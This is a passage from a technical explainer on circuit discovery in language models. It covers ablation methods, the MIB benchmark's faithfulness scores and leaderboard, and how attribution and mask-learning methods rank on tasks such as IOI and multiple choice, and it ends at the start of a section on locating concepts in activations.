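a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over the prompts x

Here M(x) is the full model's prediction, M(x, a) is its prediction with the component set to a, and L measures the difference between them. The constant a is the same for every prompt, so it contains no information about any particular prompt.

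No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than a*. This includes replacements drawn at random, because each draw picks one constant from many, and the average damage across many constants cannot be lower than the damage from the best one. Zeros and a* both remove all the information about the prompt, so if zeros do more damage, the excess must come from spoofing.

Li and Janson compared six replacements for the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 Small on IOI. The last column below gives the damage to the median component as a multiple of the damage from the learned constant.

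| Replacement | Source of the values | Relative damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | None | 9.0 |
| Random resampling | Another IOI prompt | 5.6 |
| Counterfactual average | Average over sentences with unrelated names | 3.2 |
| Task average | Average over IOI prompts | 3.0 |
| Counterfactual activation | The same sentence with unrelated names | 1.1 |
| Learned constant | Gradient descent | 1.0 |

Most of the damage from setting a component's activations to zero therefore has little to do with what the component contributes. Counterfactual activations do almost as little damage as the learned constant because the original and counterfactual sentences share most of their words, so the replacements are rarely inconsistent with the surrounding activations.

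The differences are larger for whole circuits. With 1,000 edges, about 3% of those in GPT-2 Small, the best IOI circuits under learned constants had 32% less loss than the best under counterfactual activations, 62% less than the best under averages, and 88% less than the best under random resampling. Li and Janson conclude that small circuits explain more of the behaviour than earlier tests suggested.

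That conclusion calls for caution because a constant learned on IOI sentences can supply information that all the prompts share, including the fact that a name repeats, which Wang and colleagues took care to remove. The circuit then doesn't have to compute that information itself. Learned constants are a good way to measure how much a component helps distinguish one IOI prompt from another, but they can hide the components that recognise an IOI prompt in the first place.

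The best constants also take a lot of computation to find, since they depend on which other components the researcher ablates. Li and Janson consider it impractical to relearn them for every candidate in a search that removes edges one at a time. Counterfactual activations need no training, but somebody has to write a suitable counterfactual for each task. They also vary with the prompt, so they may leak information that helps the ablated model.

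MIB scores all circuits using counterfactual activations, which can favour methods that also search with them. Arad and colleagues report that one fast search method achieves a CMD (0 is best) of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 Small when it searches with counterfactual activations, compared with 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with learned constants. In Qwen the three scores are much closer, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16, so a mismatch between search and test doesn't always worsen the score much.

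### How the counterfactual sets the task

Researchers who use counterfactual activations still have to choose the counterfactual. Information shared by both prompts survives the ablation, so the circuit only has to supply what differs.

In MIB's car dealership sentence, for example, a name still repeats if John makes the offer instead of Nick, so a circuit can leave out components that only detect repetition. The ABC version repeats no name, so the circuit must include those components if the model relies on them.

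The effect is stronger in multiple choice. If the correct option is the fourth, labelled D, the model has to find that option and then produce its label.

- If the counterfactual changes only the labels, from A–D to 1–4, the right option is still the fourth. Components that find it can behave identically in both prompts, so the circuit needs only the parts that turn "fourth" into "D".
- If the counterfactual moves the right option but keeps the labels, the circuit has to find the option. The list of labels is the same in both prompts, so components that merely store it can stay outside.
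- If both change, the circuit has to do both jobs.

A circuit from the first comparison could have perfect faithfulness yet include no components that process the question. Calling it "the multiple-choice circuit" would be misleading, because it is only the circuit that produces the label for a given position. A claim about a circuit should therefore name both the task and the counterfactual. MIB pairs each prompt with a fixed counterfactual so that everyone uses the same comparison.

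### How MIB is organised

Twenty-three researchers from ten institutions, including Northeastern University and the Technion, built MIB and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. The benchmark has one track for circuits and another for locating concepts in a model's activations. The circuit track uses the four tasks and four language models from the previous section and scores eleven task-model pairs, counting addition and subtraction as one task. It also includes a fifth model, which the researchers trained to contain a known circuit.

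Each task has four sets of examples:

| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Multiple choice | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |

Researchers search for circuits on the training set, adjust their methods on the validation set and check progress on the public test set. Nobody outside the project can see the private test set. For IOI, it contains names and objects that don't occur in the public training or test data, so a circuit that works only for particular names will do badly. The private multiple-choice set has only 50 questions, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

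To get a private score, a researcher uploads circuits to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The upload can be either nine circuits of different sizes or one file that scores every component by importance, from which MIB selects the highest-scoring components for each size. Each account can make two valid submissions a week, which limits how far anyone can tune a method to the hidden questions. The results appear on a public leaderboard.

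MIB's test fixes most of the choices that Miller and colleagues listed. It runs the original prompt, replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from the paired counterfactual, and measures the logit difference. This makes the scores comparable, though a method that ranks first under these settings might not do so under others. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites Miller and colleagues for the finding that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. The toolkit, a software library, therefore runs six different checks on each circuit. These describe a single circuit more fully but don't produce the one number that a leaderboard needs to rank methods.

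### Measuring the size of a circuit

MIB lets researchers choose whether to build circuits from nodes, edges or single dimensions of an activation. To compare them, it converts every circuit into a number of edges. A node counts as all of its outgoing edges, and a node with only some of its dimensions counts as the same fraction of those edges. The weighted edge count is

|C| = sum over the edges (u, v) in C of (dimensions of u in the circuit / all dimensions of u)

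where u is the component that sends its output along the edge and v is the one that receives it. MIB divides this count by the number of edges in the full model. If a component has 768 dimensions and 100 outgoing edges, for example, keeping 192 dimensions counts as 192 / 768 × 100 = 25 edges.

This conversion makes some nodes count as many more edges than others. In the version of GPT-2 Small with about 32,000 edges, each attention head has three separate inputs, and a component can send its output to every input in the later layers. A head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, or 1.26% of the total, while a head in the last layer has 2. A node circuit that includes even one first-layer head would therefore exceed a 1% limit, even if only a few of that head's connections matter. An edge circuit can include only those few, which gives it an advantage at small sizes.

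### From one ratio to two scores

Faithfulness measures a single circuit, so MIB scores a method by combining the faithfulness of several circuits. The nine submitted circuits may contain at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the edges. The full model is the tenth point, at 100%, where faithfulness is 1 by definition. Plotting faithfulness f against the proportion of edges k gives a curve, and MIB's scores are areas on that graph.

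Mueller and colleagues use two scores because researchers had used "faithfulness" for two aims: finding the parts that help with the task, and reproducing the model's behaviour, including its failures. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) serves the first aim and is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) serves the second and is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, so the best score is 0.

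The trapezoidal rule approximates both areas. It joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas of the resulting strips:

CPR = sum of (k₂ − k₁) × (f₁ + f₂) / 2

CMD = sum of (k₂ − k₁) × (|1 − f₁| + |1 − f₂|) / 2

In each strip, k₁ and k₂ are neighbouring circuit sizes, and f₁ and f₂ are the faithfulness scores at those sizes.

Circuits of randomly chosen edges should score badly. Suppose they recover nothing at any size up to 50%. The strips up to that point add 0 to CPR. The last strip is 0.5 wide and rises from 0 to 1, so CPR is 0.5 × (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.25. For CMD, the strips from 0.1% to 50% add 0.499 × 1, and the last one adds 0.25, for a total of 0.749.

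A method can therefore score 0.25 on CPR without having found anything, because the whole score comes from the full model at the end of the curve. Arad and colleagues report CMD scores between 0.68 and 0.75 for random circuits, close to the calculated value, with the lowest scores on Gemma. If smaller random circuits recover nothing, a score of 0.69 means that a random half of Gemma's edges recovers about 15% of the behaviour.

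### Scores above 1

CPR has no upper limit, because faithfulness can exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) describes an extreme case in Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters. One circuit for processing ambiguous sentences had a faithfulness of 3.48. As the researchers added more components, the value moved slowly and unevenly towards 1.

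That circuit is a worse copy of the model than an empty circuit, since its distance from 1 is 2.48 and an empty circuit's is 1.

High values are common on MIB. One established method scores 3.20 on CPR for IOI in Gemma. The full model contributes 0.25 of this, so the weighted average of faithfulness at the other sizes must be about 3.9. The same method's CMD for Gemma is 0.04. This appears to contradict the CPR score, because a series of circuits with a CMD of 0.04 has a curve so close to 1 that its CPR must lie between about 0.96 and 1.04.

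The two scores must therefore come from different circuits. The method gives each edge an importance score, which is positive if the edge favours the correct answer and negative if it works against it. Keeping the edges with the highest positive scores produces a high CPR, while keeping those with the largest effects in either direction produces a circuit that behaves more like the model. A method can do well on both measures without finding a single circuit that does well on both.

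A CPR close to 1 doesn't show that a circuit resembles the model either, because faithfulness above 1 at one size can offset low faithfulness at another. Suppose the circuits have a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 20% and 1.875 at 50%. Their CPR is exactly 1.0, but their CMD is about 0.70, nearly as bad as that of random circuits.

### Why large circuits dominate

The circuit sizes are unevenly spaced. Six of the nine submitted circuits contain 5% of the edges or fewer, but the strips between them cover only a small part of the horizontal axis. The trapezoidal rule weights each interior point by half the distance between its two neighbours. The 1% circuit has a weight of (0.02 − 0.005) / 2 = 0.0075, and the 50% circuit has a weight of (1 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.4.

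In the following invented example, faithfulness starts at 0.1 and reaches 1 at the 10% size. The last column shows each weight multiplied by the distance of faithfulness from 1.

| Circuit size | Faithfulness | Weight | Contribution to CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.00045 |
| 0.2% | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.0016 |
| 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.0024 |
| 1% | 0.6 | 0.0075 | 0.0030 |
| 2% | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.0040 |
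| 5% | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.0040 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

CMD is about 0.015, close to perfect, although the 1% circuit recovers only 60% of the behaviour. In GPT-2 Small, the 1% circuit would have about 325 edges, which is already a lot for a person to interpret. The 10% circuit, the first to match the model, would have over 3,000.

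Large circuits dominate the score because of the formula itself, whichever model or method a researcher tests. The circuits with 1% of the edges or fewer have a combined weight of 0.014, while the 20% and 50% circuits have a combined weight of 0.6. If the 1% circuit failed completely and all the others were perfect, CMD would be 0.0075. A 50% circuit with a faithfulness of 0.98 would add slightly more than that to CMD, 0.008.

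This makes small differences between good scores hard to interpret. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, several methods have a CMD of 0.02 and several others 0.03. That 0.01 difference could mean that one method's small circuits are far better, or that its 50% circuit is closer to the model by 2.5 percentage points. Only the first would matter much to someone looking for a circuit small enough to understand.

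One remedy is to publish faithfulness at all ten sizes. Another is to measure the area on a logarithmic axis, where going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. If the curve stays between 0 and 1, dividing the area by the length of that axis keeps the score in the same range. The example above would then score 0.28 instead of 0.015, and the random circuits would score 0.95. The linear axis is still reasonable because a method should also rank the less important edges sensibly, but a low CMD on it is little evidence of how faithful the smallest circuits are.

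### Combining scores on the leaderboard

The leaderboard has a column for each combination of model and task and gives two overall figures. One is the plain average, which determines the order of the methods. The other, labelled "Score", first passes each result x through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that compresses extreme values:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 1)))

The sigmoid turns a CPR of 1 into 0.50, 2 into 0.88 and 3 into 0.98. Going from 1 to 2 adds almost four times as much as going from 2 to 3, which stops one huge result from making up for several poor ones. Suppose one method has CPRs of 3.2 and 0.5 on two tasks, and another has 1.6 on both. The first method has the higher plain average, 1.85 against 1.60. After the sigmoid, the second has the higher average, 0.77 against 0.63.

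The leaderboard applies the same function to CMD, where it makes less sense because useful scores all lie near 0. Lower is still better, but a perfect CMD of 0 becomes a "Score" of 0.12, and a random circuit's 0.75 becomes 0.38. The curve is about half as steep near 0 as near 0.75, so an improvement on a poor result changes the "Score" more than an equal improvement on a good one.

The leaderboard shows neither overall figure for a method that is missing a result in even one selected column, and it places such methods at the bottom. A low position may mean only that a team didn't run its method on the larger models. Visitors can restrict the table to the models or tasks that a partial submission covers, and the leaderboard then shows its average over those columns.

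## Circuit discovery methods and how they rank

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit largely by hand, starting from the heads that write the answer and working backwards to the heads that feed them. Automatic methods first score every edge or node by its importance to the task, then use the scores to choose a circuit of the required size. The methods in MIB differ mainly in how they compute the scores, and the number of model runs they need ranges from one per edge to a few for all the edges together.

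### Patching one edge at a time

In edge activation patching, the researcher runs the original prompt but replaces the value carried by one edge with its value from the counterfactual prompt. The edge's score is the resulting fall in the logit difference. This score is exact for that edge and prompt, but each edge needs its own run on every prompt. GPT-2 Small has 32,000 edges, so scoring them all on 1,000 prompts takes 32 million runs.

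ACDC, the search algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, also tests edges one at a time. It starts at the output and works backwards, permanently removing any edge whose removal changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. Later tests therefore take earlier removals into account, but the search is still slow.

### Estimating every edge from a gradient

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these runs with an estimate. A gradient gives the rate at which the logit difference changes when an activation changes slightly. One backward pass through the model computes the gradient for every component's input, and the method multiplies it by the size of the change that patching would make:

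score(u → v) = (a_u − a′_u) · ∂m/∂x_v

Here a_u is the output of component u on the original prompt, a′_u is its output on the counterfactual prompt, x_v is the input of component v, and m is the logit difference. The dot denotes the dot product. For each pair of prompts, the method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges the model has.

Suppose an edge carries the values (2, 1) on the original prompt and (0, 2) on the counterfactual, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). The difference between the values is (2, −1), so the score is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 1.2. The method predicts that patching this edge would lower the logit difference by 1.2. A negative score would mean that the edge works against the correct answer.

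The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant between the original value and the counterfactual one. Suppose a later component caps a signal at 2, and the signal is 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching lowers the component's output from 2 to 0. But small changes to a signal of 4 don't affect the output, so the gradient is 0 and the edge scores 0.

Integrated gradients (IG) reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values. With five evenly spaced points (0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4), the gradient is 1 at the two points below the ceiling and 0 at the other three. The average is 0.4, so the score is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, much closer to the true value of 2.

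MIB includes two versions of EAP-IG. EAP-IG-inputs blends the embeddings of the two prompts in varying proportions and runs the whole model on each blend, so all components move towards their counterfactual values together. EAP-IG-activations blends an internal activation directly and leaves the earlier computation unchanged. The inputs version needs one backward pass per blend to cover all edges. The activations version needs more because it repeats the blending for different parts of the model.

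The inputs version also contains an approximation that Arora and colleagues call a misspecification. The method averages the gradients and then multiplies by the component's total change, although the component may change much more between some blends than others. If a component doesn't change over the first half of the path, where the gradient is 0, and changes by 4 over the second half, where the gradient is 1, its real contribution is 4. But the average gradient is 0.5, so the score is 2. An older technique called conductance multiplies each gradient by the change at that step and gets 4.

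### Nodes, information flow and learned masks

Node attribution patching (NAP) applies the same formula to a component's whole output. This gives far fewer scores than an edge method, but effects along different edges can cancel. A head that adds 3 to the logit difference through one later component and subtracts 3 through another scores 0, whereas an edge method would give both connections large scores.

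Information flow routes, which Ferrando and Voita proposed in 2024, need neither a counterfactual nor a gradient. For each component, the method computes the share of its input that comes from each incoming edge, and the shares add up to 1. An edge can have a large share because it carries information the task doesn't depend on, such as the general topic of the sentence. The shares also add up to 1 for an irrelevant component, so they mean little until a search from the output shows that the component matters.

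Mask-learning methods choose a circuit's edges through training. In Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling, each edge has an adjustable probability of staying in the circuit. At every training step, the method keeps some edges, ablates others and partially ablates a few by random amounts. The gradients for the partially ablated edges show whether keeping more of an edge would bring the output closer to the full model's. The method uses these gradients, along with a penalty for keeping edges, to adjust the probabilities.

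Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, use noise instead of counterfactual activations. They replace each activation h with

λh + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as the activation, and λ is a learned number between 0 and 1. Training pushes the altered model's output towards the original while penalising the information that gets through. Components that keep a high λ form the circuit. No one has to write counterfactual prompts, and the method adjusts all components together, but it has to train a new mask for every task.

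*CircuitKIT* (2026), the toolkit by Seth and colleagues, compares how long the methods take. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, finding and testing a circuit took 66 seconds with EAP and 87 with EAP-IG. ACDC took 24 to 133 times as long and scored poorly, although the toolkit's developers attribute the poor score to having to fit its edges into a fixed number of nodes. EAP and EAP-IG each recovered 60% of the known IOI heads. When the test replaced everything outside the circuit with zeros, EAP reached a faithfulness of 0.88 and EAP-IG only 0.70. MIB, which uses edges and counterfactual activations instead, ranks EAP-IG above EAP.

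### Turning scores into a circuit

The simplest way to choose a circuit of k edges is to take the k edges with the highest scores. Some of these may be useless, because an edge into a head does nothing unless another edge in the circuit carries that head's output onwards. MIB's greedy search starts at the output and works backwards, adding high-scoring edges into components already in the circuit, and then removes anything left unconnected.

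In the small example below, the budget is three edges.

| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| A → B | 6 |
| C → output | 4 |
| input → C | 3 |
| input → A | 2 |
| B → output | 1 |

The three highest-scoring edges include A → B, which leads nowhere without B → output. The greedy search selects C → output and then input → C, for a total score of 7. It next picks B → output but has to discard it because no selected edge leads into B. The best connected circuit is input → A → B → output, with a total score of 9. The greedy search misses it because the circuit's last edge, B → output, has the lowest score.

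The search ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by the score's absolute value for CMD, so a strongly harmful edge ranks near the bottom for CPR and near the top for CMD.

### What MIB found

Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods (the EAP family) and learned masks outperformed the other approaches. The table below averages the scores that Arad and colleagues list for eleven model-task pairs. The last column covers the CMD scores that Arora and colleagues report for Llama's five tasks. All the attribution methods in the table use counterfactual activations.

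| Method | CPR, all pairs | CMD, all pairs | CMD, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 1.30 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| NAP-IG | 0.89 | – | 0.41 |
| NAP | 0.59 | – | 0.45 |
| Information flow routes | – | – | 0.59 |
| Random edges | – | 0.72 | 0.74 |

EAP-IG-inputs has the best average on both measures, but its lead over plain EAP is large only on CPR. Sign errors are a likely reason. Giving an important edge the wrong sign doesn't affect the ranking by absolute value used for CMD, but it moves the edge to the wrong end of the ranking used for CPR. On IOI in Qwen, EAP has a passable CMD of 0.15 but a CPR of 0.26, almost exactly what circuits that recover nothing would get. EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 1.63 on the same task and model.

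Node methods do badly on most model-task pairs. On IOI, NAP's CPR lies between 0.26 and 0.30 for all four models, so its circuits recover almost none of the model's performance. MIB counts all of a node's outgoing edges toward circuit size, which contributes to the low scores, and cancellation between edges may contribute too. On multiple choice, however, NAP-IG has a CPR of 1.87 on Llama, against 1.05 for EAP-IG-inputs, and is also slightly ahead on Gemma. Selecting whole nodes may include fewer unnecessary edges when a component is useful through many of its connections.

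Information flow routes have an average CMD of 0.59 on Llama, but the score varies widely by task. It is 0.22 on arithmetic and 0.83 on IOI, where choosing edges at random does better.

Exact edge patching performs surprisingly differently across models. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, it does very well, with a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.30, which is higher than that of any of its approximations. On the same task in Qwen, it does much worse, with a CMD of 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG-inputs. MIB has no results for exact patching on the two larger models, so we can't tell which case is more typical.

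### Why an exact score can mislead

An approximation can beat the exact method because the exact score measures only how much the output changes when one edge is removed and all the others are intact. A circuit test removes thousands of edges together.

Suppose two edges carry signals a and b, either of which is enough to produce the answer. The output is a + b, capped at 1. Both signals are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching either edge alone changes nothing, so each edge's exact score is 0, even though patching both removes the answer. EAP-IG-inputs moves both signals from 0 to 1 together. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each edge scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to 1, which is the effect of patching both edges.

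Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, give a general form of the argument. They consider two edges into the same component and compare the effect of changing both with the sum of the effects of changing each alone. For small changes, the difference is approximately

Δ₁ᵀ Q Δ₂

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes to what the two edges carry, and Q contains the second derivatives of the task measure with respect to the component's input. If everything after that point were linear, Q would be zero and separate scores would simply add up. Since language models aren't linear, no list of independent edge scores can always predict what happens when several edges change.

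In the IOI circuit, the distortion is large enough to reverse a ranking. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured how much the logit difference fell when they patched the Name Mover Heads and, separately, their backups. The Name Movers scored 0.14 and the backups 0.74. When the researchers also held selected later heads at their original values, so that these heads could not compensate for the patch, the Name Movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

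This explanation probably doesn't account for all of Qwen's 0.49. EAP-IG-activations also varies internal activations without moving the whole prompt, so in the example with two sufficient edges it would give both a score of 0. Yet its CMD on IOI in Qwen is 0.01.

### The 2025 competition

The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop held a shared task to improve on these results. Three teams entered eight circuit methods, and two of the teams built on EAP-IG.

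Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores and changed how they selected edges. They had noticed that some scores change sign with the sample of prompts. Across ten samples, this happened to 9.1% of edges on IOI in GPT-2 and 6.5% on multiple choice in Qwen. They made three changes:

- **Sign filtering.** They drew ten new samples from the training prompts, with replacement, and computed each edge's score on every sample. They kept an edge only if the 95% confidence interval around its mean score lay clearly on one side of zero.
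- **A positive-edge ratio.** Ranking by absolute value can select too many harmful edges. With a ratio of 0.6 and a budget of 100 edges, the method first takes the 60 highest positive scores, then fills the other 40 places by absolute value.
- **Integer programming.** A solver looks for the connected circuit with the highest total score, which in the small example above would find the path through A and B.

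Sign filtering raised CPR on all six model-task pairs in the validation tests. On IOI in Qwen, for example, CPR rose from 2.26 to 2.62, but CMD also rose from 0.03 to 0.28, which is much worse. Edges with unstable signs apparently do little for the correct answer, but the circuit may still need them in order to match the model's behavior.

On the public test set, Nikankin and colleagues used integer programming with the positive-edge ratio for CMD and with sign filtering for CPR. Each combination improved four of the six pairs, mostly by small amounts; CMD on IOI in GPT-2, for example, fell from 0.0308 to 0.0294. The solver found circuits with much higher total scores than those from the greedy search, but they were hardly more faithful. The team concludes that the edge scores don't closely match the edges' true importance. A better search can't correct that, and integer programming becomes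 impractical as the number of edges grows.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined several methods. Their parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP and the two IG versions. Their sequential ensemble starts with EAP-IG-inputs and refines the result with edge pruning, a learned-mask method. It converts the absolute EAP-IG-inputs scores into initial probabilities of keeping each edge, then trains the mask for 1,000 steps. The trained mask's scores are unsigned, so the team took the signs from either EAP-IG or the mask's gradient. A hybrid ensemble averages the trained mask's scores with the three sets of scores used in the parallel ensemble.

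Brunello and colleagues scored entire paths from input to output using a method called isolating path effects. It alters what the components along one path pass to each other so that only that path changes, whereas patching a single edge affects every path through it.

The table lists each method's CMD, then its CPR, on the private test set for the three pairs every team had to enter. The entry for Nikankin and colleagues combines all three of their changes.

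| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.73 | 0.05 / 1.15 |
| Parallel ensemble | 0.02 / 2.11 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.07 / 0.79 |
| Sequential ensemble | 0.03 / 2.37 | 0.02 / 1.71 | 0.07 / 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |
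| Path effects | 0.02 / 2.24 | 0.57 / 0.35 | – / 0.45 |

The hybrid ensemble improves average CPR from 1.59 to 1.83, but its average CMD is the same as the baseline's. Like exact edge patching, the path method does well on GPT-2 but fails on Qwen.

Arad and colleagues, who organised the competition, concluded that all the submissions matched or beat the strongest baselines. The submissions look better in their report than in the table above. They describe every score as a private-test result, but their EAP-IG-inputs figures for these three pairs are identical to the public-test figures that Mondorf and colleagues list. The baseline row above uses the private-test results from Mondorf and colleagues, and the entry from Nikankin and colleagues does not improve on it for any of the three pairs. That row may also contain an error, since its two CMD values for Qwen match those that Arad and colleagues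 list for EAP-IG-activations, not EAP-IG-inputs. Differences of a few hundredths in CMD are therefore weak evidence for any of these methods.

The baselines are also hard to reproduce. Mondorf and colleagues say they couldn't match the published public-test scores exactly. Nikankin and colleagues ran the greedy EAP-IG baseline on IOI in Gemma and got a CPR of 5.62, while the published figure is 3.20. That gap is far larger than any gain from their new selection methods, so a fair comparison requires running the baseline and the new method with the same code.

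Most of the results table is empty. The ensembles have scores for only three of the eleven pairs, none of them on Gemma or Llama. The path method has scores for the same three, plus a poor CMD of 0.54 for arithmetic in Llama. Nikankin and colleagues covered nine pairs. On multiple choice in Llama, their entry has a poor CMD of 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs, but a better CPR, 1.22 compared with 1.05. The organisers caution that missing scores may reflect a shortage of memory or an approaching deadline rather than how much computation a method needs, and they did not compare running times. They concluded that "there is no clear winner" and that the best method seems to depend on the measure.

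### New methods in 2026

The leaderboard stayed open after the competition, and several papers from 2026 report new scores. Arora and colleagues tested relevance patching, which takes about as much compute as EAP. When computing the gradient, it treats the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the multipliers inside each activation function as constants. This makes most of the model linear in the backward pass and leaves the forward pass unchanged.

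The remaining non-linear step is in Llama's MLPs, which multiply two signals together. If the signals are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but multiplying each signal by its gradient and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Relevance patching halves the gradient at this step so that the scores add up to 12.

Arora and colleagues' results don't fully support their claim that relevance patching is the best attribution method on MIB. On Llama, the only MIB model they tested, its average CMD is 0.08, the same as plain EAP's. It has the best score outright on ARC-Challenge, at 0.15 against 0.18 for EAP, and ties for first on IOI and arithmetic, but EAP does better on multiple choice and ARC-Easy. The figures also come from the best-performing of several variants.

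Relevance patching has a clearer advantage for smaller components. In a subject-verb agreement task, about 200 individual MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness in Llama. Relevance patching outperformed integrated gradients in almost every setting on this task, using one backward pass instead of ten.

*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports CMD and CPR scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG on three tasks. Its method is therefore an alternative to gradient-based scoring, but it does not change the ranking much.

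*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns its scores with masks that ablate everything outside the top k components. Its edge version ranked first on the official leaderboard in September 2026, with an average of 5.6. This must be the plain average of CPR, since the leaderboard's other overall figure cannot exceed 1. EAP-IG-inputs averages 1.56 in the table of MIB results.

A CPR of 5.6 implies that, weighted by size, the circuits favour the correct answer about seven times as strongly as the full model does, since (5.6 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 7.1. Such circuits are very good at isolating what helps the correct answer, but they would be worse copies of the model than random edges, because the area between their faithfulness curve and the line at 1 must be at least 4.6. The method could still do well on CMD with a different set of circuits.

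Vaidyanathan and colleagues criticise CPR for rewarding this kind of overshoot. Their own method, JuntaLearner, looks for attention heads that matter as a group. It repeats three steps:

1. Draw sets of heads at random, favouring heads with higher learned weights.
2. Patch each whole set, optionally holding some later heads at their original values so that they can't act as backups, and measure how much performance falls.
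3. Raise the weights of heads that appear in the most damaging sets.

The sets start large, which reveals effects that appear only when several heads are missing, and then shrink to separate the important heads from the rest. The computation required doesn't grow with the number of candidate heads.

On MIB's public test set, a single untuned run of JuntaLearner beat the circuits released with *Matryoshka attribution* on CMD but not on CPR. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the circuits from the model, removing JuntaLearner's also damaged the target task more, and damaged other tasks less in proportion. JuntaLearner is trained to find heads whose removal hurts performance, which probably gives it an advantage on the removal test. Its lead on CMD is stronger evidence for the method, because it was not trained to optimise that score.

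### Choosing a method

For a small model such as GPT-2, EAP-IG-inputs is a good starting point for either score. It runs in minutes, and ranking its edges by absolute value gives a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03 on IOI, which leaves little room for improvement. Exact patching is feasible at this size and useful as a check, but its result on Qwen is a reason not to rely on it alone. If the aim is a high CPR, good options are to rank the edges by signed score and filter out those with unstable signs, or to use the hybrid ensemble. *Matryoshka attribution* has the highest reported CPR and suits researchers willing to train the scores.

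Exact patching of every edge is infeasible in a model the size of Llama-3.1 8B. Plain EAP and relevance patching both need only one backward pass per prompt and have the lowest average CMD, so the extra passes for integrated gradients bring no clear benefit on that metric. Relevance patching is the better choice if the circuit will consist of individual neurons. For CPR, EAP-IG-inputs is worth the extra computation, averaging 1.23 on Llama's five tasks against 0.80 for EAP. Multiple choice is again the exception, and NAP-IG is also worth trying on that task.

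## Locating a concept inside the model's activations

Even a perfectly faithful circuit shows which components matter, but not what information they pass on. MIB's second track tests claims about that information, such as the claim that a particular part of one activation holds the carried 1 when the model adds two numbers.

### From an algorithm to a prediction

A researcher first writes the hypothesis as a small algorithm. For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues use the method taught in schools, which adds the units digits, sets the carry to 1 if their sum exceeds 9 and to 0 otherwise, and then adds the two tens digits and the carry. The carry is a causal variable because changing it changes the result of the later steps. The hypothesis is that some features of the model's activations play the same role.

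An interchange intervention tests this by giving one variable the value it has for a different input and leaving everything else alone. MIB's example uses 17 + 25 as the original prompt and 30 + 47 as the counterfactual:

1. Run the algorithm on 30 + 47. The units digits add up to 7, so the carry is 0.
2. Run the algorithm on 17 + 25 with the carry fixed at 0. The units digit of the answer is still 2, but the tens digit is now 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. The algorithm predicts 32 instead of 42.
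3. Run the language model on 30 + 47 and save the features that supposedly hold the carry.
4. Run the model on 17 + 25, overwrite only those features with the saved values, and compare its answer with 32.

If the model still outputs 42, the swap had no effect. If it outputs 77, the swap transferred the whole counterfactual sum. An output of 32 is informative because it is correct for neither prompt.

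MIB repeats this for many pairs of prompts, again counting only pairs that the model answers correctly without intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. If the model and the algorithm agreed on every swap, the algorithm would be a causal abstraction of the model, a simpler description that responds to interventions in the same way.

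### Choosing coordinates

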